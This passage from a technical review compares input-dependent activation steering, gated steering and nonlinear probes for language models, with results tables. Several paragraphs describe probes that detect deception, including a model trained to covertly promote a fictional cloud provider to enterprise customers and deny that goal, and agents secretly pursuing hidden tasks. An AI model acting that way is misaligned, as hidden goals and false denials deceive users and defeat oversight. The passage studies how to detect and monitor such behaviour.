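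Scaling can still move a coordinate towards the wrong answers. If the coordinate averages −1 for right answers and −3 for wrong ones, scaling it up makes it more negative. Scaling can also reverse an activation's sign, although Feng and colleagues describe it as preserving the sign. The best values of α in their main experiments ranged from 8 to 100. At α = 8, the factor 1 − 0.9α is −6.2, so a coordinate that AUSteer is supposed to suppress changes sign and grows to about six times its original magnitude.

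Both methods nevertheless improved accuracy. On seven multiple-choice tasks with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version of SADI that scales attention heads averaged 70.1%, compared with 68.4% for CAA and 64.9% without steering. The versions that scale hidden states and neurons scored 66.1% and 67.2%, respectively, below CAA. Across five tasks, the better of two AUSteer versions beat CAA by 2.6 to 2.9 points in each of three models.

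Comparing each method with a fixed vector applied to the same kind of component helps show how much varying the direction contributes. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Test | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEEA (min-perp) | TruthfulQA, six models | 60.1 | 66.4 | 75.2 |
| SADI | Five tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 63.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| AUSteer | Five tasks, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

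AUSteer kept two-thirds of its improvement when a fixed vector replaced its input-dependent scaling. Replacing its chosen coordinates with random ones lowered performance by 4.9 points, so the choice of where to steer mattered more than making the change depend on the input.

The gap between SADI and its masked fixed vector probably overstates SADI's advantage over fixed steering. The masked fixed vector had a lower average score than both CAA (67.4) and ITI (66.5) on the same five tasks. SADI's average lead over the better of those two methods on each task is 1.7 points.

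### A map that leaves harmless inputs alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, learn a matrix Δ that turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h' = h + λ·Δh

Δh should be zero for harmless prompts and equal to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. The method first collects activations from harmless prompts and finds their null space, the directions along which they have almost no component. It then restricts Δ to act only on the part of an activation that lies in this null space. Finally, it fits Δ by least squares, with a penalty on large weights, so that Δh is roughly r for harmful prompts.

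Suppose harmless activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one is (3, 2). The null space of the harmless activations is the second coordinate, so Δ can multiply r by half of that coordinate. The harmful prompt then gets all of r and the harmless ones get none. A new harmless prompt at (4, 1) would get half of r, so harmless prompts are protected from steering only if they resemble the sample. In real models, the null space is also approximate, because Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components as zero.

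AlphaSteer turns out to vary only the strength. Because the fit has the same target r for every harmful prompt, its solution always has the form Δ = r·wᵀ, which gives

Δh = (w·h)·r

This is the CLAS formula without the constant, with weights fitted by least squares instead of by training on completions. AlphaSteer therefore could not reproduce the shifts (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The same fitting procedure could reproduce them if the engineer gave it a different target vector for each context, provided a linear map could separate the contexts.

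The next table shows the average share of attacks each model resisted, across seven ways of disguising 100 harmful questions, and its average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness.

| Attacks resisted / usefulness (%) | Unsteered | Fixed vector | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 67.1 | 100.0 / 29.1 | 80.6 / 30.2 | 91.9 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 77.6 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 97.3 / 75.9 |
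| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 / 63.8 | 99.4 / 2.4 | 73.0 / 25.3 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

The fixed vector resisted slightly more attacks than AlphaSteer, so AlphaSteer's only advantage over it is that the model stays more useful. With CAST, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests. Sheng and colleagues think CAST's gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts, which better settings might have avoided.

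*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports that DSAS achieved a better trade-off than AlphaSteer in three models. It also argues that AlphaSteer has more parameters and is harder to interpret, because its behaviour depends on three interdependent estimation steps, whereas DSAS has one readable gate value per token. The form of Δ weakens both arguments, because w·h is also one number per token, and with 4,096-entry activations, w and r together have 8,192 numbers per layer, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix.

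### Changing how attention works

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) changes the model's attention instead of adding a vector. At each layer, attention turns every token's activation into a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys to set how much of each value to bring in, and an output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. MetaSteer adds a small trained correction to the query, key, value and output matrices at every layer. The prompt contains both the instruction and a description of the wanted concept, so the same set of corrections is used for every concept.

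The corrections stay fixed after training, but their effect depends on the context. Leaving out details such as token positions, the score between tokens i and j changes by

(zᵢ·M·zⱼᵀ) / √d

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the tokens' normalised activations as row vectors, d is their length, and M is a matrix that depends only on the model's weights and the corrections. The formula is a weighted sum of products of entries from the two activations, so it can represent an interaction. For instance, M could raise the score only when the current token belongs to an essay assessment and the earlier token belongs to a claim of expertise.

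This flexibility requires much more data than a difference of means. Jafari and colleagues trained the corrections on pairs of answers, one expressing a concept and one not. For the Gemma models, they used 61,857 pairs covering 11,779 concepts but only 216 different instructions. For the Llama and Qwen models, they used 164,845 pairs covering 15,771 concepts but only 142 instructions.

The main results compare MetaSteer with prompting, so they do not measure its gain over a fixed vector. On AxBench, which scores answers from 0 to 2 for how well they express a concept, follow the instruction and read fluently, MetaSteer scored 1.51 to 1.62 across six models, and prompting scored 0.97 to 1.53. MetaSteer's own prompt also describes the concept, so its score reflects both the description and the corrections.

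### Comparing the directions

Jafari and colleagues also tested whether MetaSteer learns the same directions as a fixed vector. For each of 150 concepts, such as answering in Korean or contrasting two viewpoints, they computed two vectors in the model's last layer. One was the CAA direction, computed from examples with and without the concept. The other was the average shift in the prompt's activation when MetaSteer applied the concept to different instructions. They measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors and averaged it over six models.

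The vectors agreed more for broad changes, such as the language or format of the answer, and less for concepts such as discourse development and argument framing. Jafari and colleagues suggest that these concepts depend more on context. They also caution that a low cosine with one fixed direction does not rule out another fixed direction.

The caveat matters because the test averages MetaSteer's shifts over instructions before comparing them with the CAA direction. Suppose MetaSteer shifts activations by (1, 1) for one instruction and (1, −1) for another. These shifts are perpendicular, but their average is (1, 0), so the cosine with a CAA direction of (1, 0) is 1. If the shift is instead (0, 1) for every instruction, the cosine is 0 even though the shift never changes. The test therefore cannot show whether MetaSteer's direction changes with the instruction. Measuring how closely the individual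 shifts agree with each other, as Braun did for training examples, would test this directly.

### Data, size and interpretability

More flexible steering does not always need more parameters. AUSteer stores at most 100 coordinates and their strengths, far fewer than the 4,096 entries of a typical fixed vector. MetaSteer, however, has about 13.6 million trained parameters for Llama-3.1-8B. MetaSteer lowered general-knowledge exam scores by at most 0.6 points in the six main models, but it sometimes weakened refusals when Jafari and colleagues moved the harmful part of a request into the concept description.

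Overfitting is a risk even for the small methods, because they choose from many candidates. Suppose AUSteer uses 100 pairs to rank 150,000 coordinates, none of them related to the task. If the coordinates vary independently, about 12 will point the same way in at least 70 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, almost certainly none would point the same way in at least 70% of them. IDEEA's clusters have a similar problem, since each direction depends on only part of the data. When Wang and colleagues used the data to set the number of positive and negative clusters for each head, performance fell further.

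MetaSteer has far more data, but its training and test splits use the same instructions. The test split can therefore measure how well it handles new concepts, but only the outside benchmarks test it on new instructions.

Input-dependent edits are also harder to explain. With one labelled vector per context, an engineer can see that the system treated a user as an expert and check whether that was right. IDEEA chooses between unlabelled clusters separately at every selected head, which can mean dozens of choices per token.

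Those clusters also may not match the contexts that matter. K-means groups examples by their largest differences, and essays probably differ more by subject than by whether the writer claims to be a professor. The engineer might then get one flattery direction for history essays and another for biology essays, both averaged over experts and beginners. To avoid this, the engineer would need examples labelled by claimed expertise, but clustering was meant to make such labels unnecessary.

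### Does a gain reveal the model's own encoding?

Steering that changes with the context can outperform a fixed vector even if the model represents the behaviour the same way in every context. Flexible interventions can succeed for other reasons, as CLAS did on several tasks with random directions. SADI and AUSteer multiply existing activation values, so the change they make varies with subject and wording even if neither affects the behaviour. Different inputs may also need different steering because of how later layers process them, even if the behaviour has only one direction at the steered layer.

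Swapping the vectors between contexts would be more informative. To study flattery, a researcher could compute one steering vector from conversations with self-described experts, one from conversations with beginners, and one from a mixture of the same size, then try all three on new users of both kinds. If each group's vector works best for that group, and the other group's vector does worse than the mixed one, the direction that controls flattery at that layer depends on claimed expertise. If all three work equally well, a single direction is enough. The two-by-two test on the same conversations would then show whether the activations contain the interaction.

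A similar check for IDEEA, which needs no labels, would be to steer with a direction drawn at random from its pool. If that steers as well as the direction its rule selects, the gain does not come from matching the direction to the input.

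## Nonlinear probes for reading behaviour and context together

A researcher can also look for an interaction by reading activations instead of changing them. A linear probe can read the product of two features only if the product has its own direction, as in Marks's XOR experiments, whereas a nonlinear probe can compute the product from the two features.

### Adding a product term

The simplest nonlinear probe adds a quadratic term to the linear one:

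score = w0 + w·h + hᵀWh

W is a matrix with a weight for every pair of entries in h, so hᵀWh is a weighted sum of products of two entries. The engineer from the earlier example wants to flag departures from the pattern "flatter experts, be candid with everyone else". Let h = (b, c), where b is 1 for a flattering reply and c is 1 if the user claims expertise. Set w0 = −0.5 and w = (1, 1). Let W have zeros on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere, which makes the quadratic term −2bc.

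| Case | b | c | Linear part | Product term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid, no claim | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Flattering, no claim | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Candid, claim | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flattering, claim | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

The product term affects only the last case, which the linear part gets wrong.

In a real model, each feature is spread over thousands of entries. The method still works because the product of two weighted sums is a weighted sum of products of entries. But an activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct products, and most datasets are too small to fit a weight for each one.

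*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a theoretical reason to use polynomial probes. Two models with identical outputs can have last-layer activations that differ by a rotation, a stretch and a shift, so a family of probes should work equally well on both. If the family must also have a limited number of adjustable weights and contain every weighted sum of its members, only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify. This is not a strong argument against small neural networks, because the weighted-sum condition excludes them by definition and the argument covers only the final layer. In an experiment on whether two tokens agree, adding a single product of two weighted sums of the activations to a linear probe raised the AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points.

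### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use powers up to the fifth while keeping the number of weights manageable. The term of degree k in their truncated polynomial classifier is

λ1·(u1·h)^k + λ2·(u2·h)^k + … + λ64·(u64·h)^k

Each u is a learned direction and each λ is a learned weight. The form is symmetric because every factor in a power uses the same direction, so the classifier doesn't need separate weights for "entry 5 times entry 9" and "entry 9 times entry 5". The XOR example needs only one direction, u = (1, −1), since (b − c)² is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. For Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 entries, this form reduces the quadratic term from about 14.5 million weights to 344,128.

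Oldfield and colleagues train the terms one at a time:

1. They average a prompt's activations over its tokens at one layer and fit an ordinary linear probe.
2. They freeze the linear probe, add the quadratic term, and train only the new weights so that the two terms together classify the prompts well.
3. They freeze those weights too, and repeat the process for the third, fourth and fifth powers.

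An engineer can therefore stop after any term and still have a working classifier. Training all the terms together made the shortened classifiers unreliable.

This makes early exit possible. After each term, the system converts the running score to a probability and stops if that probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, a linear score of 3 gives a probability of 95%, so the system stops. A linear score of 0.5 gives 62%, so the system computes the quadratic term. If that adds 2, the probability rises to 92% and the system stops. With a suitable τ, early exit often matched the full polynomial while using little more computation than a linear probe.

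However, early exit could miss a gate that rarely matters. Suppose 95% of users make no claim of expertise, and half of the replies to each kind of user are flattering. The best linear probe then gives every flattering reply a 95% probability of departing from the pattern, including replies to users who claim expertise, where flattery is normal. With τ = 0.1, the system would stop before computing the product term that would correct this mistake. An engineer who suspects a gate should therefore always compute the quadratic term.

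### Results on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. It has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. The table gives F1 scores, with each probe's layer chosen on validation data. The bilinear probe uses a low-rank quadratic form, and the neural network has one hidden layer and about as many parameters as the polynomial.

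| F1 (%) | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear probe | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Neural network | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial, five terms | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points, or 0.87 on average. In Llama, the bilinear probe did better still.

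The gains were much larger for some kinds of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10% more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about either individuals' private information or social stereotypes. It was up to 6% more accurate than a neural network with early exits. But each category contains only a fraction of the 1,700 test prompts, and chance probably inflates the largest gains.

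WildGuardMix also doesn't isolate gated behaviours, because its labels describe the prompt rather than a behaviour that the model shows in one context and not in another. Higher powers can help a probe even when features don't interact. For example, the square of a single reading is large for both unusually high and unusually low values.

Inspecting the probe's weights does not show whether it has learned a gate. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the first two terms gave a total score of 18.11, but the strongest pairs of entries contributed only 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs are hard to interpret. To find a gate, a researcher would have to measure products of meaningful features, such as flattery and claimed expertise.

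### Multiplying before or after averaging

The two features may also appear at different tokens, with the claim in the user's message and the flattery in the reply. Suppose one text has flattery at its first token and the claim at its second, giving (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has both at its first token and neither at its second, giving (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both texts average to (0.5, 0.5), so a probe that averages over tokens first, like the truncated polynomial, can't distinguish them.

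Covariance probes multiply entries of the activation together at each token before averaging over tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that these probes summarise how the entries vary together across tokens. In the example, the average product of the two coordinates is 0 for the first text and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying first is useful if attention has already carried information about the claim to the reply's tokens. If it hasn't, averaging first can still combine the two features, although a short claim in a long conversation will contribute very little to the average.

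A small neural network can compute XOR without explicit products. It needs only two hidden units that output zero for negative inputs, which give max(0, b − c) + max(0, c − b). A probe called "bilinear" may not be able to compute XOR. For example, Lee and colleagues use the name for a version of their Othello probe, but it is linear in the activation.

### Linear and nonlinear probes under changed conditions

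A more flexible probe can fit its training data better and still do worse on new data. In Qwen3 30B, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on validation prompts drawn from the WildGuardMix training set, but by only 0.04 points on the test set.

However, the polynomial carried over well to another dataset. Without retraining, Gemma's polynomial caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and flagged 12.5%. The polynomial did better on both measures, so a different threshold alone can't explain the gain.

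Results from 2026 mostly show small differences between linear and nonlinear probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles. A neural network raised the AUC by 0.037 on average, and its confidence interval overlapped the linear probe's in 15 of 16 conditions. On the style furthest from the textbook, replacing logistic regression with a difference of means raised the AUC more, by 0.070.

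Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and tested the probes on agents secretly pursuing a second task. In most of the larger models, the four probes' AUCs were within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, neural networks 0.94, and a covariance probe and a small transformer 0.98 each. The neural networks used the same activations as the linear probes, so their gain came from nonlinearity. The other two probes also combined information across tokens and layers, which may explain their further gain.

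How a probe combines tokens can matter more than whether it is linear. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of the requests. An attention probe, which contains a neural network and learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 87.9%. A linear probe that used the highest moving average of its scores missed only 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that combines a neural network with a maximum over short windows, which missed 3.0% of the requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

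Better training data is another alternative to a more complex probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that attention probes performed only slightly better than simple averaging, but that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved performance significantly.

An engineer who knows the relevant contexts can also train a separate linear probe for each. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, raised the AUC for detecting deception by 0.032 with a single improved probe, and by 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception. They chose the matches with hindsight, so the second figure is an upper limit. Such a system can itself be a quadratic probe. If a linear reading c of the context blends two linear probes, the score is

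(1 − c)·(w1·h) + c·(w2·h)

which contains products of entries of h.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a behaviour known to be gated. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. For customers on the free tier, they trained it to behave like the original model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, their probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but 2% of the same denials when addressed to free customers.

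They suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free customers. The result shows that a probe for lying in general can respond to a gated lie without any training on the gate. It doesn't show that the probe needs to be nonlinear, because a linear probe would produce the same pattern if lying had its own direction.

### Does the probe compute the interaction itself?

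A nonlinear probe's success is hard to interpret because the probe may have computed the result that the researcher attributes to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word a random label, such as a part of speech, and keeping the label the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

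They applied the test to ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random labels.

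With gated behaviours, the main risk is that the probe, not the model, multiplies the behaviour and context signals together. Even in Marks's network with shuffled weights, which had learned nothing, a quadratic probe could have recovered the XOR of "Alice" and "not" by multiplying its readings of the two words. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) relies on linear probes for a similar reason, although nonlinear probes were more accurate and led to the same conclusions.

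This matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model encodes the behaviour, but not to an engineer who only wants an accurate detector or a steering gate like the one in DSAS.

### Controls, smaller probes and interventions

Control tasks only partly address the objection. A quadratic probe needs very few weights to multiply two features, so it could be bad at memorising random labels and still compute the interaction itself. High selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats as a sign that the activations encode a property, would not rule this out.

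Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task with random labels, although other experiments in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Activations contain the identity of the word, which a probe can use to predict these labels.

Controls work better when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in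 Qwen 2.5 7B. For flattery, a researcher could shuffle the labels separately among experts and among beginners. A probe that detects only the kind of user would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

Another reply is to limit the probe's capacity. Oldfield and colleagues matched their polynomial to neural networks of the same size, but it had 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe. A stricter test would first fit separate linear probes for flattery and claimed expertise, then compare two classifiers built on their readings:

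w0 + w1·b + w2·c

w0 + w1·b + w2·c + w3·b·c

The second probe has only one more weight, so any improvement is unlikely to come from memorisation. An improvement would show that the product helps predict the label, but not that the model has computed the product by that layer.

Only an intervention can show what the model uses. If the product of b and c has its own direction, the researcher can move activations along it while keeping the readings of b and c constant, and check whether the behaviour changes. Without such a direction, the researcher cannot change the product without changing b or c, but can still add the flattery direction on prompts with and without a claim of expertise. If this affects the output more in one context than in the other, that would show that later layers combine the two features.

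### Steering along a probe's gradient

A nonlinear probe can also supply a steering direction. At any activation, its gradient is the direction in which its score rises fastest. A linear probe has the same gradient, w, everywhere. For the XOR probe, with score b + c − 2bc − 0.5, the gradient is

(1 − 2c, 1 − 2b)

The gradient's first coordinate is 1 when the user claims no expertise and −1 when the user claims some. Following the gradient therefore adds flattery in the first case and removes it in the second, without a separate gate.

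Moving along the second coordinate changes the model's representation of the user, which can cause trouble. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), so a full step leads to (1, 1), where the score is −0.5 again. An engineer can avoid this by keeping only the flattery part of the gradient, which leads to (1, 0) and a score of 0.5.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use this idea to steer several behaviours at once. Their method, K-Steering, trains a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise all the behaviours from an activation. While the model generates text, K-Steering changes each activation by

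h' = h − α·∇L(h)

L is the average score of the unwanted behaviours minus the average score of the wanted ones, and ∇L is its gradient. The network's hidden units are either off or linear, so the gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off. K-Steering in effect divides activation space into regions and applies a fixed vector in each. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that the classifier covers only a fixed set of behaviours, so adding another requires retraining it.

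### Gradient steering against fixed vectors

Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on conversational tones, such as casual or empathetic, and on ten debating styles. They compared it with CAA, the difference-of-means method, and raised the strength of each as far as they could while keeping the text coherent. The table shows how much each method raised the probability of the wanted behaviours, according to a classifier on the model's final layer.

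| Behaviours at once | Method | Tones, OLMo 2 7B | Tones, Llama 3.2 3B | Tones, Mistral 7B | Debate, OLMo 2 7B | Debate, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| One | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Two | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Two | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
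| Three | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering won every comparison except the one for two tones in Mistral. But the classifier that measured success had the same design as the one that supplied the gradients, though it was trained on different data. Some of the measured success may therefore come from changes that such classifiers respond to but readers would not notice.

K-Steering had a smaller advantage over CAA when GPT-4o-mini judged the generated text. For each model, dataset and number of behaviours, Oozeer and colleagues chose the combination where the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. K-Steering scored higher with the judge in 10 of these 15 cases, averaging 0.30 to CAA's 0.26. For single debating styles in Llama, where the classifier had shown the largest advantage for K-Steering, CAA scored 0.38 and K-Steering 0.37.

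The advantage disappeared when the researchers steered at every layer. Over six pairs of debating styles, each with one style to add and one to avoid, K-Steering won twice, lost twice and tied twice.

K-Steering had fewer side effects than CAA on a short general-knowledge exam. Llama scored 57.3% both without steering and with K-Steering, but between 52.8% and 55.5% with CAA. K-Steering requires more computation, however, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier at every token.

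K-Steering trains a classifier and computes a new direction for each input, while CAA does neither. These experiments therefore don't show whether K-Steering's gain comes from changing the direction. A useful control would average the classifier's gradients over many inputs and add the result as a fixed vector. If that worked as well as K-Steering, the gain would come from the classifier.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compares directions from linear and neural-network probes more directly, in Llama-3-8B. They worked about equally well, except that the neural-network directions were about 50% better at strengthening a "Chinese" persona. Neither this experiment nor Oozeer and colleagues' tests involved context-gated behaviours, where a direction that changes with the input should help most.

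## Comparisons with fixed vectors and with prompting

Most of the gains described so far come from researchers testing their own methods, which they have reason to tune more carefully than the baselines. Evaluations by other researchers are a useful check. Of five published in 2026, three include a method that gates steering or otherwise adapts it to the input, and only one includes prompting.

### Five steering methods and one gate

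*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest test of a gate. It compares five steering methods in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three use a difference of means and two use a principal component. Some add the vector to the activation, and others remove its direction.

Each vector was meant to suppress refusal, or to reduce one of two kinds of hallucination or one of two kinds of bias. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict a text in the prompt, and extrinsic ones are unsupported claims about the world. Implicit bias means choosing stereotyped answers, and explicit bias means agreeing with toxic statements about a group.

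Siu and colleagues then tested the steered models on 18 datasets, which also covered sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and political views. They summarised the results with two formulas:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

side effects = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The first average covers the datasets for the target behaviour, and the second covers all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so raising a score from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. In the second formula, squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling each other out. If steering raises one of four other scores by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged, the result is about 7 points.

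A side effect can therefore be an improvement, but most were not. When Siu and colleagues separated improvements from harmful changes, leaving out political views, the harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total.

### Two baselines for the gate

In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues filtered out any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They measured the change with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and set the limit at an average of 0.1. In a second setting, they dropped this filter and used whichever vector worked best on the target.

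In the third setting, they added a gate modelled on CAST and again dropped the filter, because the gate is meant to leave ordinary prompts unaffected. The gated setting therefore differs from the standard one in two ways, which makes its results harder to interpret.

The comparison with unfiltered vectors comes closest to isolating the gate's effect, because the layer and strength were the same in nearly every case the paper lists. The gate kept or improved effectiveness and reduced side effects for refusal and hallucination. Without the gate or the filter, side effects were often more than twice as large as in the standard setting.

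Filtered vectors and gated vectors are two ways of limiting side effects. For refusal, the gated vectors were more effective than the filtered ones and had similar side effects. For hallucination, they were usually more effective but had slightly larger side effects. A fourth setting that combined the filter and the gate would have shown whether gating the milder, filtered vector works better still.

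The gated setting did worse for bias, the target for which the choice of baseline matters least. The filter changed the selected layer or strength in only two of 30 cases for bias, compared with 12 of 30 for hallucination.

### Why the gate failed on bias

Siu and colleagues say the gate opened when it should have stayed closed because the bias prompts resembled the Alpaca prompts used to calibrate it. Their calibration scores don't fit this explanation well. For implicit bias, the gates in Llama separated the two kinds of prompt with F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97, and three of the five in Qwen reached 0.98. The gates for extrinsic hallucination in Gemma scored only 0.70 to 0.78, and a gate that opened on every validation prompt would have scored about 0.70.

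A gate that is always open is equivalent to a fixed vector, so opening too often can't fully explain why gated steering was less effective than a fixed vector. The gate must also have stayed closed on some of the bias prompts.

The format of the questions may be part of the problem. Siu and colleagues put the same request for a short answer before the bias questions and several other multiple-choice tests, including ones on science and morality. A gate calibrated only against Alpaca instructions could end up detecting this request or the multiple-choice format. It would then do well in calibration but still open on unrelated tests. Counting how often each gate opened on each dataset would show whether this happened.

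As a shortcut, they also built the gate from one of the candidate steering vectors instead of computing a separate condition vector. For bias and hallucination, these vectors come from contrasting correct and incorrect answers, so they were not designed to recognise a kind of prompt.

Some side effects remained even where gating helped. Gated steering against intrinsic hallucination made Llama considerably more biased and worse at moral judgement. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a closed gate would have left their answers unchanged. All the remaining side effects must therefore come from non-target prompts that opened the gate.

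### CAST and SADI as baselines

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared a new method called SKOP with CAST and with SADI, which scales the input's own activations. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction) and truthful answers. A language model scored the first three from 1 to 4. They also tested the model on instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics under the same steering.

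The table averages their scores for the first three behaviours and for the four ability tests.

| Method | Three behaviours (1–4) | Truthful and informative (%) | Ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| CAA (fixed vector) | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| CAST | 2.08 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| SKOP (fixed vectors) | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

CAST produced about 40% of CAA's effect and about 53% of its loss in ability. A gate that opened at random on half of all prompts would be expected to produce half of the effect and half of the loss, so CAST's gate was no better than chance at preserving ability for a given effect. With CAST, the mathematics score fell from 75.2% to 41.8%, so the gate must have opened on many mathematics problems.

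SADI did much better, achieving at least 95% of CAA's effect at about 36% of its cost. This is the best result for input-dependent steering in an independent test.

Both comparisons give the adaptive methods an advantage, however, because Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise steering, with no limit on side effects. With CAA, the model scored 25.0% on the science questions and 27.5% on common sense, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so a weaker CAA vector would have been a better baseline.

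SKOP reduces side effects in another way, by editing the fixed vectors it adds to the attention queries. In the attention heads most at risk, it removes the parts of the vector that would shift attention away from the few tokens the model relies on most. It then applies the same vectors to every input. Luo and colleagues had an interest in SKOP doing well, but its results suggest that engineers should try improving a fixed vector before adding a gate.

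They also tested whether steering could make the model put its answers in quotation marks after prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. They left the conditional methods out of this test because they had found them to have minimal effect.

### Prompting as a baseline

An engineer can also instruct the model in a prompt and state the condition there in plain words. This requires no access to activations.

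*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods for making answers from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B express one of 500 concepts. A language model scored each answer's expression of the concept from 0 to 2. The evaluation calculated side effects as the average loss on eleven other measures, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and social bias, each scaled by its range. For the prompting baseline, another model wrote a short instruction for each concept.

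In both models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having larger side effects. This result rarely depended on how much weight each side effect received. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both counts. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

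Some steering methods, however, produced stronger expression than the prompt did, and an engineer can adjust the strength of a vector more finely than that of an instruction.

One of those methods, PSR from *Steer Like the LLM*, has a gate that sets the steering strength at each token. Yang and colleagues tested it at one layer and at all layers. The table compares both versions with prompting and with three fixed vectors at a single layer of Gemma-2-2B. SSV and RePS are trained vectors. The first three results columns show changes on scales from 0 to 2 for English prompts. The last column shows the share of the overall benefit that remained in four other languages.

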